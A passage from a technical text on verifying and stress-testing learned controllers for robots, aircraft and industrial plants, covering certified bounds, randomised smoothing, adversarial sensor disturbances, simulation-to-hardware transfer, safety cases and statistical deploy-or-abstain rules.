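The team tested 25 trained networks for 500 runs each, or about 120,000 actions per network, and saw no collisions. ProVe still found unsafe inputs in all 25 networks, making up 0.05 to 0.09 per cent of inputs depending on the training run. If the test runs had visited all inputs equally often, each network would have made roughly 60 to 110 unsafe choices, so the runs evidently rarely or never reached the unsafe regions. When the team sampled near the unsafe inputs, 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of the tests ended in collisions.

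The same pattern appeared in a simulated wheeled robot that steers by 15 distance readings. Five networks collided in 1 to 2 per cent of ordinary tests, but in 17 to 23 per cent of tests started near their own unsafe inputs. Starting the other four near the first network's unsafe inputs had no such effect, so a proof about one network is weak evidence about another trained in the same way. The average share of unsafe inputs also rose with network size, from 1.69 per cent for two layers of 32 units to 4.59 per cent for six layers of 256, although each average covers only four networks.

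The adversarial rate weights every input equally, including combinations of readings that may never occur, so it is not a failure rate. The properties for the robot also covered only some of the ways it could collide.

### Acting on the guaranteed value

A controller can also use bounds while it is running. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added this ability to trained DQN controllers, which normally take the action with the highest estimated value $Q$. Their method, CARRL, assumes that the true state lies somewhere in a box around the reading $\hat s$. For each action it calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the value anywhere in that box, and it takes the action with the highest bound:

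$$a=\arg\max_a Q_l(\hat s,a),\qquad Q_l(\hat s,a)\le\min_{s\in B_\varepsilon(\hat s)}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a robot's reading shows a clear path ahead. Going straight has a value of 0.9 if the reading is right but only 0.2 if a pedestrian is slightly closer than it appears. Turning has a value of 0.6 if the reading is right and at least 0.5 throughout the box. An ordinary DQN controller goes straight, while CARRL turns. The box can have a different width for each reading, including zero for quantities the controller knows exactly.

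In one test, a network with two layers of four units balanced a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. An attack that changed each reading by up to 0.075 reduced the ordinary controller's score from 200 to 105. CARRL, which allowed for errors of up to 0.1, scored 200 under the same attack.

The second task was to steer a simulated robot past a pedestrian. A network with two layers of 64 units chose among 11 possible changes of heading. Allowing for larger errors in the pedestrian's position reduced collisions under attack, but beyond about 0.2 m the return fell sharply because the robot became too cautious. When it allowed for errors of 2 m, the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even when its readings were perfect.

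CARRL also played Pong against an adversary that moved the image of the ball by up to seven pixels. Since the ball could be in only a few places, the program evaluated each one exactly, without a relaxation. CARRL played best when the allowance roughly matched the size of the attack, and a larger allowance again made it play worse.

Calculating the bounds increased the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds for the pole and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds for the robot. Everett and colleagues also tried a tighter but slower relaxation on the robot. When the allowance was below 0.1 m, it led to the same action as the looser bounds in more than 99 per cent of steps, so the looser bounds were good enough in that range.

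CARRL's certificate limits how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state, as measured by $Q$, but it does not limit the number of collisions. The $Q$ values come from the network, and Everett and colleagues assume that training has made them correct, though they acknowledge that this is never exactly true. The values are also calculated as if the sensors will work perfectly from the next step on. The test scores are even weaker evidence, because the pole and robot experiments used a one-step gradient attack designed for the ordinary controller, not one adapted to CARRL.

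### From one action to a whole run

*Reachability analysis* extends a bound to a whole run. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states and calculates every action the network could take from them under any permitted sensor error, then every state the plant could reach one step later. It repeats this up to the time horizon. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, this proves the claim.

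The calculated sets can grow much faster than the real ones. The one-variable loop from the chapter on sensor attacks, $x_{k+1}=1.2x_k-0.7(x_k+\delta_k)$ with $|\delta_k|\le 0.1$, shows how. Let $r_k$ be the largest possible distance from the set point after $k$ steps, starting from zero. Analysing controller and plant together gives

$$r_{k+1}=0.5\,r_k+0.07$$

A tool that bounds the controller separately knows only that the action lies within $\pm0.7(r_k+0.1)$. It must allow for the controller pushing *away* from the set point, which gives

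$$r_{k+1}=1.2\,r_k+0.7\,(r_k+0.1)=1.9\,r_k+0.07$$

| Step | Analysed together | Analysed separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.131 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.140 | 47.6 |

The growth in the middle column is real, because a constant sensor error produces exactly these distances. Almost all the growth in the right-hand column comes from the method. Boxes cause a similar overestimate when a system's motion rotates the set of states. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box 1.41 times as wide, and if this happens at each of ten steps, the final box is 32 times as wide as necessary.

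The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools often had large errors of this kind. Many of them bounded the network and passed the result to a separate program for the plant. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead joins copies of the network and the plant for every time step into one large calculation, which preserves the links between them. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses curved plant dynamics between flat surfaces. Where the result is too loose, CLIPPER splits the range of either a state or a unit in the network.

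Sometimes checking one step is enough to prove a bound for all time. In the one-variable loop, if $|x|$ is at most 0.14 now, it can be at most $0.07+0.07=0.14$ at the next step, so it never exceeds 0.14. The earlier attack had already refuted a limit of 0.13, so the smallest limit that holds is above 0.13 and at most 0.14.

For a larger system, the engineer needs a function $V$ of the state that serves the same purpose as $|x|$. If the engineer can prove that $V$ falls at every step from every state in a region except the target itself, the system must settle at the target, and $V$ is called a *Lyapunov function*. A related *barrier function* is used to prove that the system cannot cross into an unsafe region. Li and colleagues explain how to check both kinds of condition with their tool and train $V$ as a second network alongside the controller. These methods avoid a long chain of growing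 sets, but a suitable $V$ can be hard to find, and failing to find one does not show that the controller is unsafe.

### Guarantees from added noise

*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the inside of the network. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) add fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading before the controller receives it. The noise partly hides the adversary's changes, because a slightly altered reading plus noise looks much like the true reading plus noise.

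Suppose the noisy controller succeeds with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks it. Success can be any property of a whole run, such as staying within 15 m of the path. Under attack, the probability of success is then at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),\qquad B=\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ limits the total size of the sensor errors $\delta_t$ over the run. The adversary may see everything that has happened so far and save its budget for critical moments. If $p$ is 0.99, the guarantee is 0.91 for $B=\sigma$ and 0.63 for $B=2\sigma$.

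The guarantee involves two probabilities. The first, given by the formula, is the chance that a run succeeds, given the randomness of the noise and the environment. The second is the confidence level of the guarantee itself, which is needed because the tester has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of runs. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence.

Strict safety claims therefore require many test runs. To prove that at most one run in 1,000 fails under attack with $B=\sigma$, the tester must show that at most one in 46,000 fails without an attack. By the rule of three, that takes about 139,000 runs without a failure. For $B=2\sigma$, it takes about 17 million.

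A total budget also covers very little error per step in a long run. A constant error $b$ over 3,000 steps requires a budget of $B=b\sqrt{3{,}000}$, or about $55b$. If the designer of the aircraft controller added noise with $\sigma=2$ m/s to the airspeed reading, a budget of $B=\sigma$ would cover a constant airspeed error of only 0.04 m/s. Kumar and colleagues found the same limitation in Pong, where their certificates were useful for a single point, which takes about 100 steps, but did not extend well to a full game.

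In single-point Pong and the pole-balancing task, the guaranteed score of the smoothed controllers was higher than what undefended controllers scored under an actual attack. Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed controllers, but the damage was much less than the bound permits, and they could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack weak. They prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions about the task, because some combination of task and policy scores exactly at the bound.

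*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both single actions and whole runs of DQN controllers. For single actions, it averages the network's value estimates over many noisy copies of a reading. The gap between the two highest averages gives a *certified radius*, and errors in the reading within that radius cannot change the chosen action. Because the averages come from samples, the radius holds only with a stated confidence.

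For whole runs, CROP offers several bounds. One states that the $p$-th percentile of return under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile $p'$ without attack:

$$p'=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the error at each step and $H$ is the number of steps. With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=\sigma/10$, the median return under attack is at least as high as the 16th percentile of the return without an attack.

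CROP computes its absolute bound by searching every sequence of actions that errors of size $\varepsilon$ could cause and taking the lowest return. The search works only if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same result, so it can't account for random gusts. The number of sequences can also grow very quickly.

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods in four environments. Radial had the best certificates in the Atari game Freeway, and a form of the smoothness penalty from Zhang and colleagues had the best in Pong. Some methods that scored equally well under attack had very different certificates.

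All these guarantees apply to the smoothed controller, so the operator must keep the noise or averaging on during deployment. More noise allows a larger budget but makes the controller less precise, and controllers tolerated much less noise in Pong than in Freeway.

### How large a controller engineers can verify

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) states that reachability analysis is practical only for controllers with at most hundreds of neurons, because the calculated sets become too loose for larger ones. It describes direct verification of motion planners with millions of neurons as intractable. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues reported significant improvements with CLIPPER, but still called scalability the central obstacle. They wrote that the best existing tools could not yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of real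 autonomous systems.

The aircraft controller from the first chapter has only 128 hidden units, so its size alone would not rule out a proof. The length of the flight is a greater problem. Modeling every step of a 120-second flight at 25 steps per second takes 3,000 copies of the network, or 384,000 hidden units, linked by nonlinear aerodynamics. An engineer might be able to prove a claim for one or two seconds but not for the whole flight.

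Designers can make bounds easier to prove by changing the controller. The 2025 study leaves the large planner unverified and adds a small, verified controller that keeps the vehicle close to the planned path. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells, which avoids much of the work of bounding a network over continuous ranges. When a proof fails, the method uses the failure to locate the parts of the controller that need repair.

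Reachability analysis also needs equations for the plant. If the aircraft's mass or aerodynamics are uncertain, the engineer can include a range for each, but this makes the sets grow faster. Smoothing instead needs enough runs to estimate $p$, usually from a simulator. Both guarantees depend on how well the model or simulator matches the real system.

A proof covers only the disturbances in the stated set. For normally distributed sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest allowing for errors of up to two standard deviations, which covers about 95 per cent of individual readings. The illustrative aircraft claim uses the same limit, but some readings on practically every flight will have larger errors, so even a correct proof of that claim would be of little use.

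## Whether test failures predict failures of the real system

A tester can learn little about the real system even after writing a precise claim, attacking the controller with thousands of adversaries and bounding its failure rate. Most such tests run in a simulator, an algorithm chooses the disturbances, and researchers often use a task because others used it before them. Any of these can keep a result from applying to the real system in use.

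A controller may start to fail at a different point in reality than in simulation. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which searches for conditions that make simulated robot arms fail to pick up and place objects, cites earlier work suggesting that trends carry over to real robots better than thresholds do. For example, if a simulated aircraft leaves its path once the rudder's response time exceeds 0.2 seconds, the tester can reasonably conclude that a slow rudder is dangerous, but not that the real aircraft will start to fail at 0.2 seconds.

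Correcting for a known simulator fault may not make simulated tests better at predicting real performance. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines errors in how simulators calculate contact between objects. In one comparison, it tests eight robot-control models on seven tasks that exist both in simulation and on a real robot. Correcting the scores for contact errors did not change the order of any two models, and the simulated and real rankings still differed on four of the 28 pairs.

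A simulated task can be a misleading test of the real system even when the physics is right. A HalfCheetah controller is rewarded for running forward, and the task includes nothing like a person standing in the way. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested large pretrained models that control a robot arm in household tasks, and scored safety separately from success. Depending on the model, 6 to 21 per cent of successful runs broke a safety rule. Some models were scored as safe in 78 to 83 per cent of runs only because they often never touched the objects. When they did touch them, they broke a rule in 30 to 54 per cent of runs.

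That leaves the disturbances, and researchers disagree about how much a worst-case disturbance says about ordinary service.

### The dispute over worst-case disturbances

A deliberate attacker is the most obvious reason to test against the worst case. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of threats to four-legged robots, notes that they are less stable while some of their feet are off the ground. An attacker watching the robot's stride on a video feed could time a small disturbance for that moment. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, objects that research on attacks usually assumes a much stronger adversary who knows the training details, can alter the readings in real time, and has the computing power to work out each change. Anyone with that much access could often send false commands to the motors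 instead, so securing the communication links may do more good than making the neural network robust.

Worst-case tests are also useful when no attacker is involved. *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) notes that a faulty sensor or a sudden load can cause disturbances similar to an attacker's. Engineers often know the largest error a sensor can make but not how often each error occurs, and a worst-case test covers every distribution of errors within that limit. Its weakness is that it also covers error patterns that no fault would produce.

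Feedback is another reason, because small errors can build up in ways that random tests rarely reveal. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, showed this with a simple learned controller for a simulated four-legged robot. Four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 N caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time. The team also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock the robot over by joystick, and three succeeded.

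A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same result. Random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, which means they cause a fall less than 0.3 per cent of the time, so the adversary may have found a failure that hardly ever happens.

Sceptics also argue that guarding against the worst case makes a controller worse at its job. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained some controllers against an adversary that attacked at every step. When tested without disturbances, these performed worse than a controller trained only with random disturbances, which the team attributes to excessive caution. The loss was smaller when the adversary was penalised for each attack and so attacked mainly at vulnerable moments. This objection applies to training against the worst case; testing makes a controller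 cautious only if its designers then train it to pass the test.

Much of the dispute comes down to a measurable question, which is how long sensor errors last. In the one-variable loop from the chapter on sensor attacks, the harmful pattern was a run of errors in the same direction. Suppose that the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between each error and the next. If the correlation fades by the same factor at every step, the standard deviation of $x$ is

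$$0.81\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+0.5\rho}{1-0.5\rho}}$$

With $\sigma=0.04$ and independent errors ($\rho=0$), $x$ is beyond the limit of 0.13 in about 6 steps in 100,000. With $\rho=0.95$, it is beyond the limit in 1.6 per cent of steps, nearly 300 times as often, although the individual errors are no larger. The worst case is therefore very unlikely for a sensor with independent errors, but close to what can be expected on a bad day from one with correlated errors. Recordings from the real sensor would show which of the two it resembles.

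### Natural changes to the image

Korkmaz's experiments are the best-known evidence that training against worst-case disturbances can backfire. They used Atari games and compared ordinary DQN-type policies with two kinds trained to resist attack. One was SA-DDQN, which adds a smoothness penalty like the one in SA-Reg, and the other was RADIAL. Instead of computing an attack, Korkmaz changed every image in the same simple way, for example by rotating it slightly, shifting it by a pixel or two, blurring it, changing its brightness and contrast, or adding compression artefacts. The measure of damage was

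$$I=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\min}}$$

which is 0 if the change does no harm and 1 if the score falls to a fixed minimum for the game.

Ordinary policies were extremely sensitive to such changes. Rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees in the game BankHeist had an impact of 0.997. In JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.913, compared with 0.451 for a standard attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the chosen action. None of these changes required knowledge of the network.

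Korkmaz then applied the same changes to the policies trained to resist attack. These are some of the impacts, averaged over ten runs:

| | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| BankHeist, blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| BankHeist, compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Pong, blur | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Pong, compression artefacts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |

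Nearly all these figures are too close to 1 to separate the methods, and blur hardly affected SA-DDQN in BankHeist, so they don't show that adversarial training made the policies worse. Stronger evidence that it did comes from a second experiment, which varied the size of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost totally but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. Korkmaz reports that the ordinary policies were also more robust over a wide range of the other changes tested this way.

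An earlier study, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), suggests why. It computed the smallest changes that altered each policy's action. These changes varied more from pixel to pixel for ordinary policies, and were smoother and spread over larger areas of the image for policies trained with SA-DDQN. The training seems to have shifted the sensitivity toward smoother changes rather than removed it, and a uniform change in brightness is the smoothest change possible.

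The 2024 workshop paper *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe* restates these findings and others by the same author. In one experiment, Korkmaz computed disturbances on an ordinary policy and applied them to an SA-DDQN policy for the same game. The impact was 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist and 0.397 in RoadRunner, while the impact of random noise was below 0.07 in all three. SA-DDQN's training therefore does not protect against every attack, even when the attacker has no access to the defended network. However, results from a handful of Atari games are not enough to support a conclusion as broad as the paper's title.

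### From Atari to a few dozen readings

SA-DDQN's guarantee covers changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as it usually does in these games, even the smallest harmful change, 3.1, is about three times that limit. The collapse is therefore consistent with the guarantee, but it shows how little the guarantee covers. An ordinary policy with no guarantee performed better under a change that a worn screen or a different camera could cause.

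Brightness changes don't apply to a controller that takes a few dozen readings as input, but one fault can still shift several readings together. In an aircraft, a leak in the tube that supplies outside air pressure affects both the altitude and airspeed readings. If the tester has set each reading's budget from realistic faults, the disturbance set includes this combined shift, and a strong attack should find it if it is harmful. The small budgets conventional in MuJoCo tests may exclude it, and in that case the Atari result is a good reason for caution. How the budget compares with real faults probably matters more here than the number of readings.

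The evidence from other tasks is more encouraging. RADIAL training helped slightly in most of the altered kitchens that Wang and Liu tested. Tests on walking robots, whose controllers read joint angles and body orientation, have so far favoured adversarial training. The adversaries in those tests made realistic changes to the quantities that go wrong on real robots, so the results don't show whether training against arbitrary small errors would help.

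### Attacks that made a real robot lose its balance

Shi and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether failures found by an adversary also occur on hardware. They mainly targeted a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller had been trained in simulation with reinforcement learning and rarely failed in the field. A team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest.

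The team limited the adversary to disturbances that the robot might meet in use. The adversary could alter the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and the commanded turning rate by up to 0.5 rad/s, shift the estimated body orientation by up to 3 degrees about each axis, and push each foot with up to 15 N. It could not alter the joint readings, because modern joint sensors have negligible errors. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so an orientation error took at least 0.2 seconds to reach 3 degrees from zero.

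The figure of 3 degrees came from experience with the robot. The team compared the robot's own estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements, and the error peaked at almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. Errors tend to be larger on rough or slippery ground.

Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning tend to jump between the extremes, which real orientation errors do not. The team therefore trained the adversary to maximise

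$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}}+r^{\text{aux}}_t\right)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\|\theta_i\|_\infty$$

The adversary loses a point for every step before the robot fails, and $r^{\text{aux}}$ rewards it for tilting or shaking the body and for overloading the motors. The last term penalises large weights $\theta_i in the layers of the adversary's network. This limits how sharply the network's output can respond to changes in the robot's state, so the disturbances become smoother.

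The adversary did not make the robot fall when its reward was the negative of the robot's reward. The robot received zero reward for falling but negative reward for walking badly, so the adversary did better by making it walk badly for as long as possible.

Within these limits, no single kind of disturbance could make the robot fall, but any two together could. For the hardware test, the team used only false commands and orientation errors, since nobody can accurately reproduce a computed sequence of pushes on a real robot. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, where the operators stopped it before it hit the ground. With the errors scaled down to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both.

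This agreement is impressive because it covers the threshold as well as the failure. But the team does not say how many times it repeated the hardware test, and tested only on flat ground. In simulation, the adversary also learned to turn the robot at the edge of a staircase before making it fall, and no one has tested that failure on hardware.

The test also does not show how likely the failure is. Shi and colleagues call the risk of meeting such failures in operation "non-negligible", and their limits keep each disturbance plausible, but the fall occurs only when false commands and orientation errors combine in a particular way over about a second. A tester could estimate how often this happens by replaying long recordings of real errors and commands.

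The team then continued the controller's training with a 5 per cent chance of meeting the adversary instead of random disturbances. A new adversary failed to make the retrained controller fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood the new attack while an operator disturbed it further. It kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller had quickly lost balance. Retraining changed the average error in following speed commands by at most 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain, so the extra robustness barely affected performance in the tasks measured.

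The new adversary may have failed only because it trained badly. In a separate experiment with the simpler controller, retraining against pushes from one side left the robot weak against pushes from the other side. In simulation, the same method also made a different four-legged robot fall, although that robot used a conventional model predictive controller, which plans movements from an explicit model, rather than a learned one.

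### Later tests on hardware

Some later work used only simulation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, describes experiments with a new attack on ANYmal in a physics simulator.

The humanoid study by Zhang, Cao and colleagues did use a real robot, a Unitree G1. They compared a controller trained with random disturbances and one trained against the adversary that saved its attacks for vulnerable moments. Both walked over each of five terrains 20 times. The numbers of successful runs were:

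| Trained with | Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 11 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Adversary | 18 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 19 |

In total, the first controller succeeded in 64 of 100 runs and the second in 90. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one on slopes about 3 per cent of the time, and a difference as large as the one on stairs about 2 per cent of the time. The differences on gravel, sand and grass are small enough to be due to chance.

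In this study, training against worst-case disturbances helped with natural ones, the opposite of what Korkmaz found in Atari. The team compared only these two controllers on the terrains and did not replay any attacks on the robot, so the study supports this training method but does not show whether failures found in simulation also occur on hardware.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, directly measured whether test failures predict failures of the real system. They studied a small wheeled rover steered by a neural network that works from camera images. They used an evolutionary search to look for small circular patches of noise that would disturb the steering across many images. They ran the resulting patches repeatedly in simulation, then tested a selection on the real rover.

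Of the patches that caused a failure in simulation, 95 per cent also caused one on the robot (a precision of 0.95). Only two-thirds of the patches that made the robot fail had also caused a failure in simulation (a recall of 0.67). These figures imply that for every 100 patches that caused a failure in simulation, about 47 others caused one only on the robot.

A failure in this simulator was strong evidence of a real one, but a pass was much weaker evidence of safety. The recall depends on how many harmless-looking patches the team selected, so it would differ in another sample. The rover steered by camera, and a controller that reads joint angles may behave differently.

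Engineers who test industrial robots seem less worried. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), half of the participants were not concerned about differences between simulator and reality, and the other half were only marginally concerned. The participants found that the simulated failures resembled ones they had seen on real robots. This impression can't reveal failures that the simulator missed. One participant would still have retested the results on a real robot.

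### Taking a failure to the plant

A tester who has found failures in simulation can check them in stages, starting with the cheapest and safest:

1. Group the failures by cause and rank the groups by plausibility. Compare the size, speed and duration of each disturbance with recordings from the real system, and set aside scenarios that could not happen.
2. Replay the remaining failures in a second simulator, preferably one with a different physics engine and an independently built model of the plant.
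3. Replay them with hardware in the loop. The real control computer runs the controller and exchanges signals with a simulated plant, which exposes delays, rounding and missed deadlines that a pure simulation leaves out.
4. Replay them on the plant within safe limits, starting with weak disturbances and with a rule for stopping early.

Replaying recorded disturbances on the real system can fail to reproduce a failure simply because the system has drifted away from the simulated states the adversary was responding to. If the disturbances reach a walking robot half a stride late, for example, different feet are on the ground. The tester should both replay the recording and run the adversary live, so that it responds to the real system. False readings and commands are easy to inject in software, but forces need a physical device and are harder to reproduce.

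Testers can check a simulator's predictions without crashing a real aircraft by flying it in weaker disturbances. Suppose the simulator predicts a largest path error of 4 m at a third of the disturbance's full strength and 12 m at full strength, against a limit of 15 m. If the real aircraft strays 5.5 m at a third of the strength, the simulator underestimates the path error by a factor of about 1.4. If the same factor applies at full strength, the aircraft would stray 16.5 m and break the limit. The factor may well change as the disturbance grows, so the tester should measure it at several strengths.

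The record should show how many failures survive each stage. An invented example for the aircraft might look like this:

| Stage | Causes tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 40 | 25 |
| Second simulator | 25 | 18 |
| Hardware in the loop | 18 | 14 |
| Plant, within safe limits | 6 | 5 |

The seven causes that disappeared in the second simulator need an explanation, because either simulator could be wrong. Tests with hardware in the loop confirmed 14 causes. Eight of these were too dangerous to try on the aircraft, and the tester should treat them as real until there is evidence against them. The aircraft reproduced five of the other six, which is encouraging for the simulator, but with so few trials the true share of causes that would recur in flight could be as low as 36 per cent.

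Testers can measure only precision from a record of failures alone. To measure recall, they must also run the same stages on scenarios that the controller passed in simulation. If 60 of these, chosen at random, also pass on the plant, the rule of three puts the share of missed failures among such scenarios below about 5 per cent. In the rover study, the team found the failures that simulation missed only because it had tested patches that looked harmless.

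## Deciding whether to deploy

After testing, the aircraft's engineers may have thousands of attack results, an estimated failure rate, a proof covering two seconds of flight and a few dozen hardware tests. No formula combines these into a single score. Engineers in safety-critical industries instead write a *safety case*, an argument that starts from a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. A reviewer can then see which claims have little evidence.

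### Building the argument

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such an argument in six stages: set the scope, write the safety requirements, plan the training and tests, train the controller, verify it, and check it inside the complete system. A separate verification team writes its own test plan, which the developers do not see while they work, so they cannot tune the controller to the final test.

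Imrie and colleagues give the example of a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 random missions, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2 per cent of the time and averaged 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team got similar results from random missions, but it also ran 250 missions that started close to the obstacle. In those, the success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to revise the training and test plans.

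The passing results were also weaker than they look. A success rate of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 missions has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 57 to 63 per cent, so it does not establish that the true rate is at least 60 per cent. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the team compared it with the average of 15.94, and many missions could still have taken more than 20 steps.

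The verification team also built a simplified model from 5,000 runs and checked the requirements on it with a program called PRISM. In the printed formulas, the codes for reaching the goal and for a collision are swapped. The reported figures suggest that the software used the right codes, but a proof of a wrongly written requirement would look just as convincing as a proof of the correct one.

For the path-following aircraft, an invented safety case might claim that controller version 3.2, with its monitor and fallback, is safe enough for figure-of-eight flights over a test range. Its main parts could look like this:

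| The argument needs | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The disturbance set covers what can go wrong in service | Sensor recordings, data sheets, a list of faults | A fault that nobody listed |
| No permitted disturbance pushes the aircraft more than 15 m off its path | No violation by several kinds of adversary tuned to this controller | A stronger adversary might find one |
| In ordinary conditions, at most one flight in 1,000 leaves the band | 3,000 random simulated flights without a failure | The assumed winds and sensor errors may be wrong |
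| The aircraft cannot leave the band suddenly | A certified bound for two seconds of flight | Slow drift, and errors in the equations |
| The simulator predicts the real aircraft | Simulated failures and passes repeated in flight at reduced strength | Behaviour at full strength |
| The fallback recovers the aircraft if the controller fails | Tests that start from the states in which the controller fails | The monitor reads the same sensors |

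If an adversary finds a violation, the engineers may still be able to argue for a probability claim, but only if the simulated flights in the third row include that kind of failure at a realistic frequency.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case also add up. If the case needs all six parts, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30 per cent. Few engineers could honestly put a number on their doubts about a simulator, but this example shows why the whole case may be unconvincing even if each of the six arguments is fairly convincing.

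### Deploy, abstain or reject

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical rule for the final decision on whether to deploy a learned controller in an industrial process. "Deploy" approves the controller, and "No-Deploy" (or "No-Go") rejects it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome is "Abstain" and a conventional controller runs the plant.

The operator first writes a contract. It contains a distribution of operating conditions (70 per cent normal and 30 per cent stressed in the experiments), the highest acceptable failure probability (5 per cent), the permitted chance of wrongly approving a controller (10 per cent), and the fallback controller. Each simulated condition then gets a score:

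$$f=1-\left(0.5\,v+0.3\,\text{CVaR}_{0.05}+0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\right)$$

$v$ is the rate of limit violations, the second term captures the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. This definition is lenient because a controller with a violation rate of 40 per cent would still pass if the other two terms were zero.

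The search concentrates on the boundary between passing and failing. As in Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model supplies a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and its uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for each untried condition $x$. Apart from some rescaling, the next run uses the condition with the highest value of

$$-|\mu(x)-0.8|+2\,\sigma(x)+\gamma\,w(x)$$

The first term favours conditions that the controller might only just pass or fail, and the second favours conditions about which little is known. The third favours conditions that are common under the contract, and its weight $\gamma$ grows during the search. Runs in conditions that the controller handles easily would do little to help decide whether to deploy it.

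A second neural network, the certifier, predicts a risk $\hat p$ from a summary of the search. The certifier may be wrong, so the team corrects it by *conformal calibration*. They take 500 other controllers and measure directly which ones are unsafe, meaning they fail in more than 5 per cent of contract conditions. For each unsafe controller, they record how far the predicted risk fell short of 1, and for each safe one they record zero. They take the 451st smallest of these 500 values as $q$.

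If the new controller comes from the same source as the 500, its shortfall is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that the shortfall exceeds $q$ is therefore at most 50 in 501, or just under 10 per cent. The rule approves the controller if $\hat p+q\le 0.05$, rejects it if $\hat p>0.05$, and abstains otherwise. The guarantee holds even with a poor certifier, but $q$ is then so large that the rule approves no controllers.

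Jang and colleagues tested the rule on two simulated processes. In the first, papermaking, the controller reads 18 sensors during an eight-hour run and must keep the paper's weight within 2 per cent of its target and its moisture within 1.5 per cent. The second, the Tennessee Eastman process, is a standard chemical plant model with 52 measured variables and 21 built-in disturbances. On average, 4.4 per cent of the controllers the rule approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best competing method. The rule gave a definite decision for 88.6 per cent of controllers.

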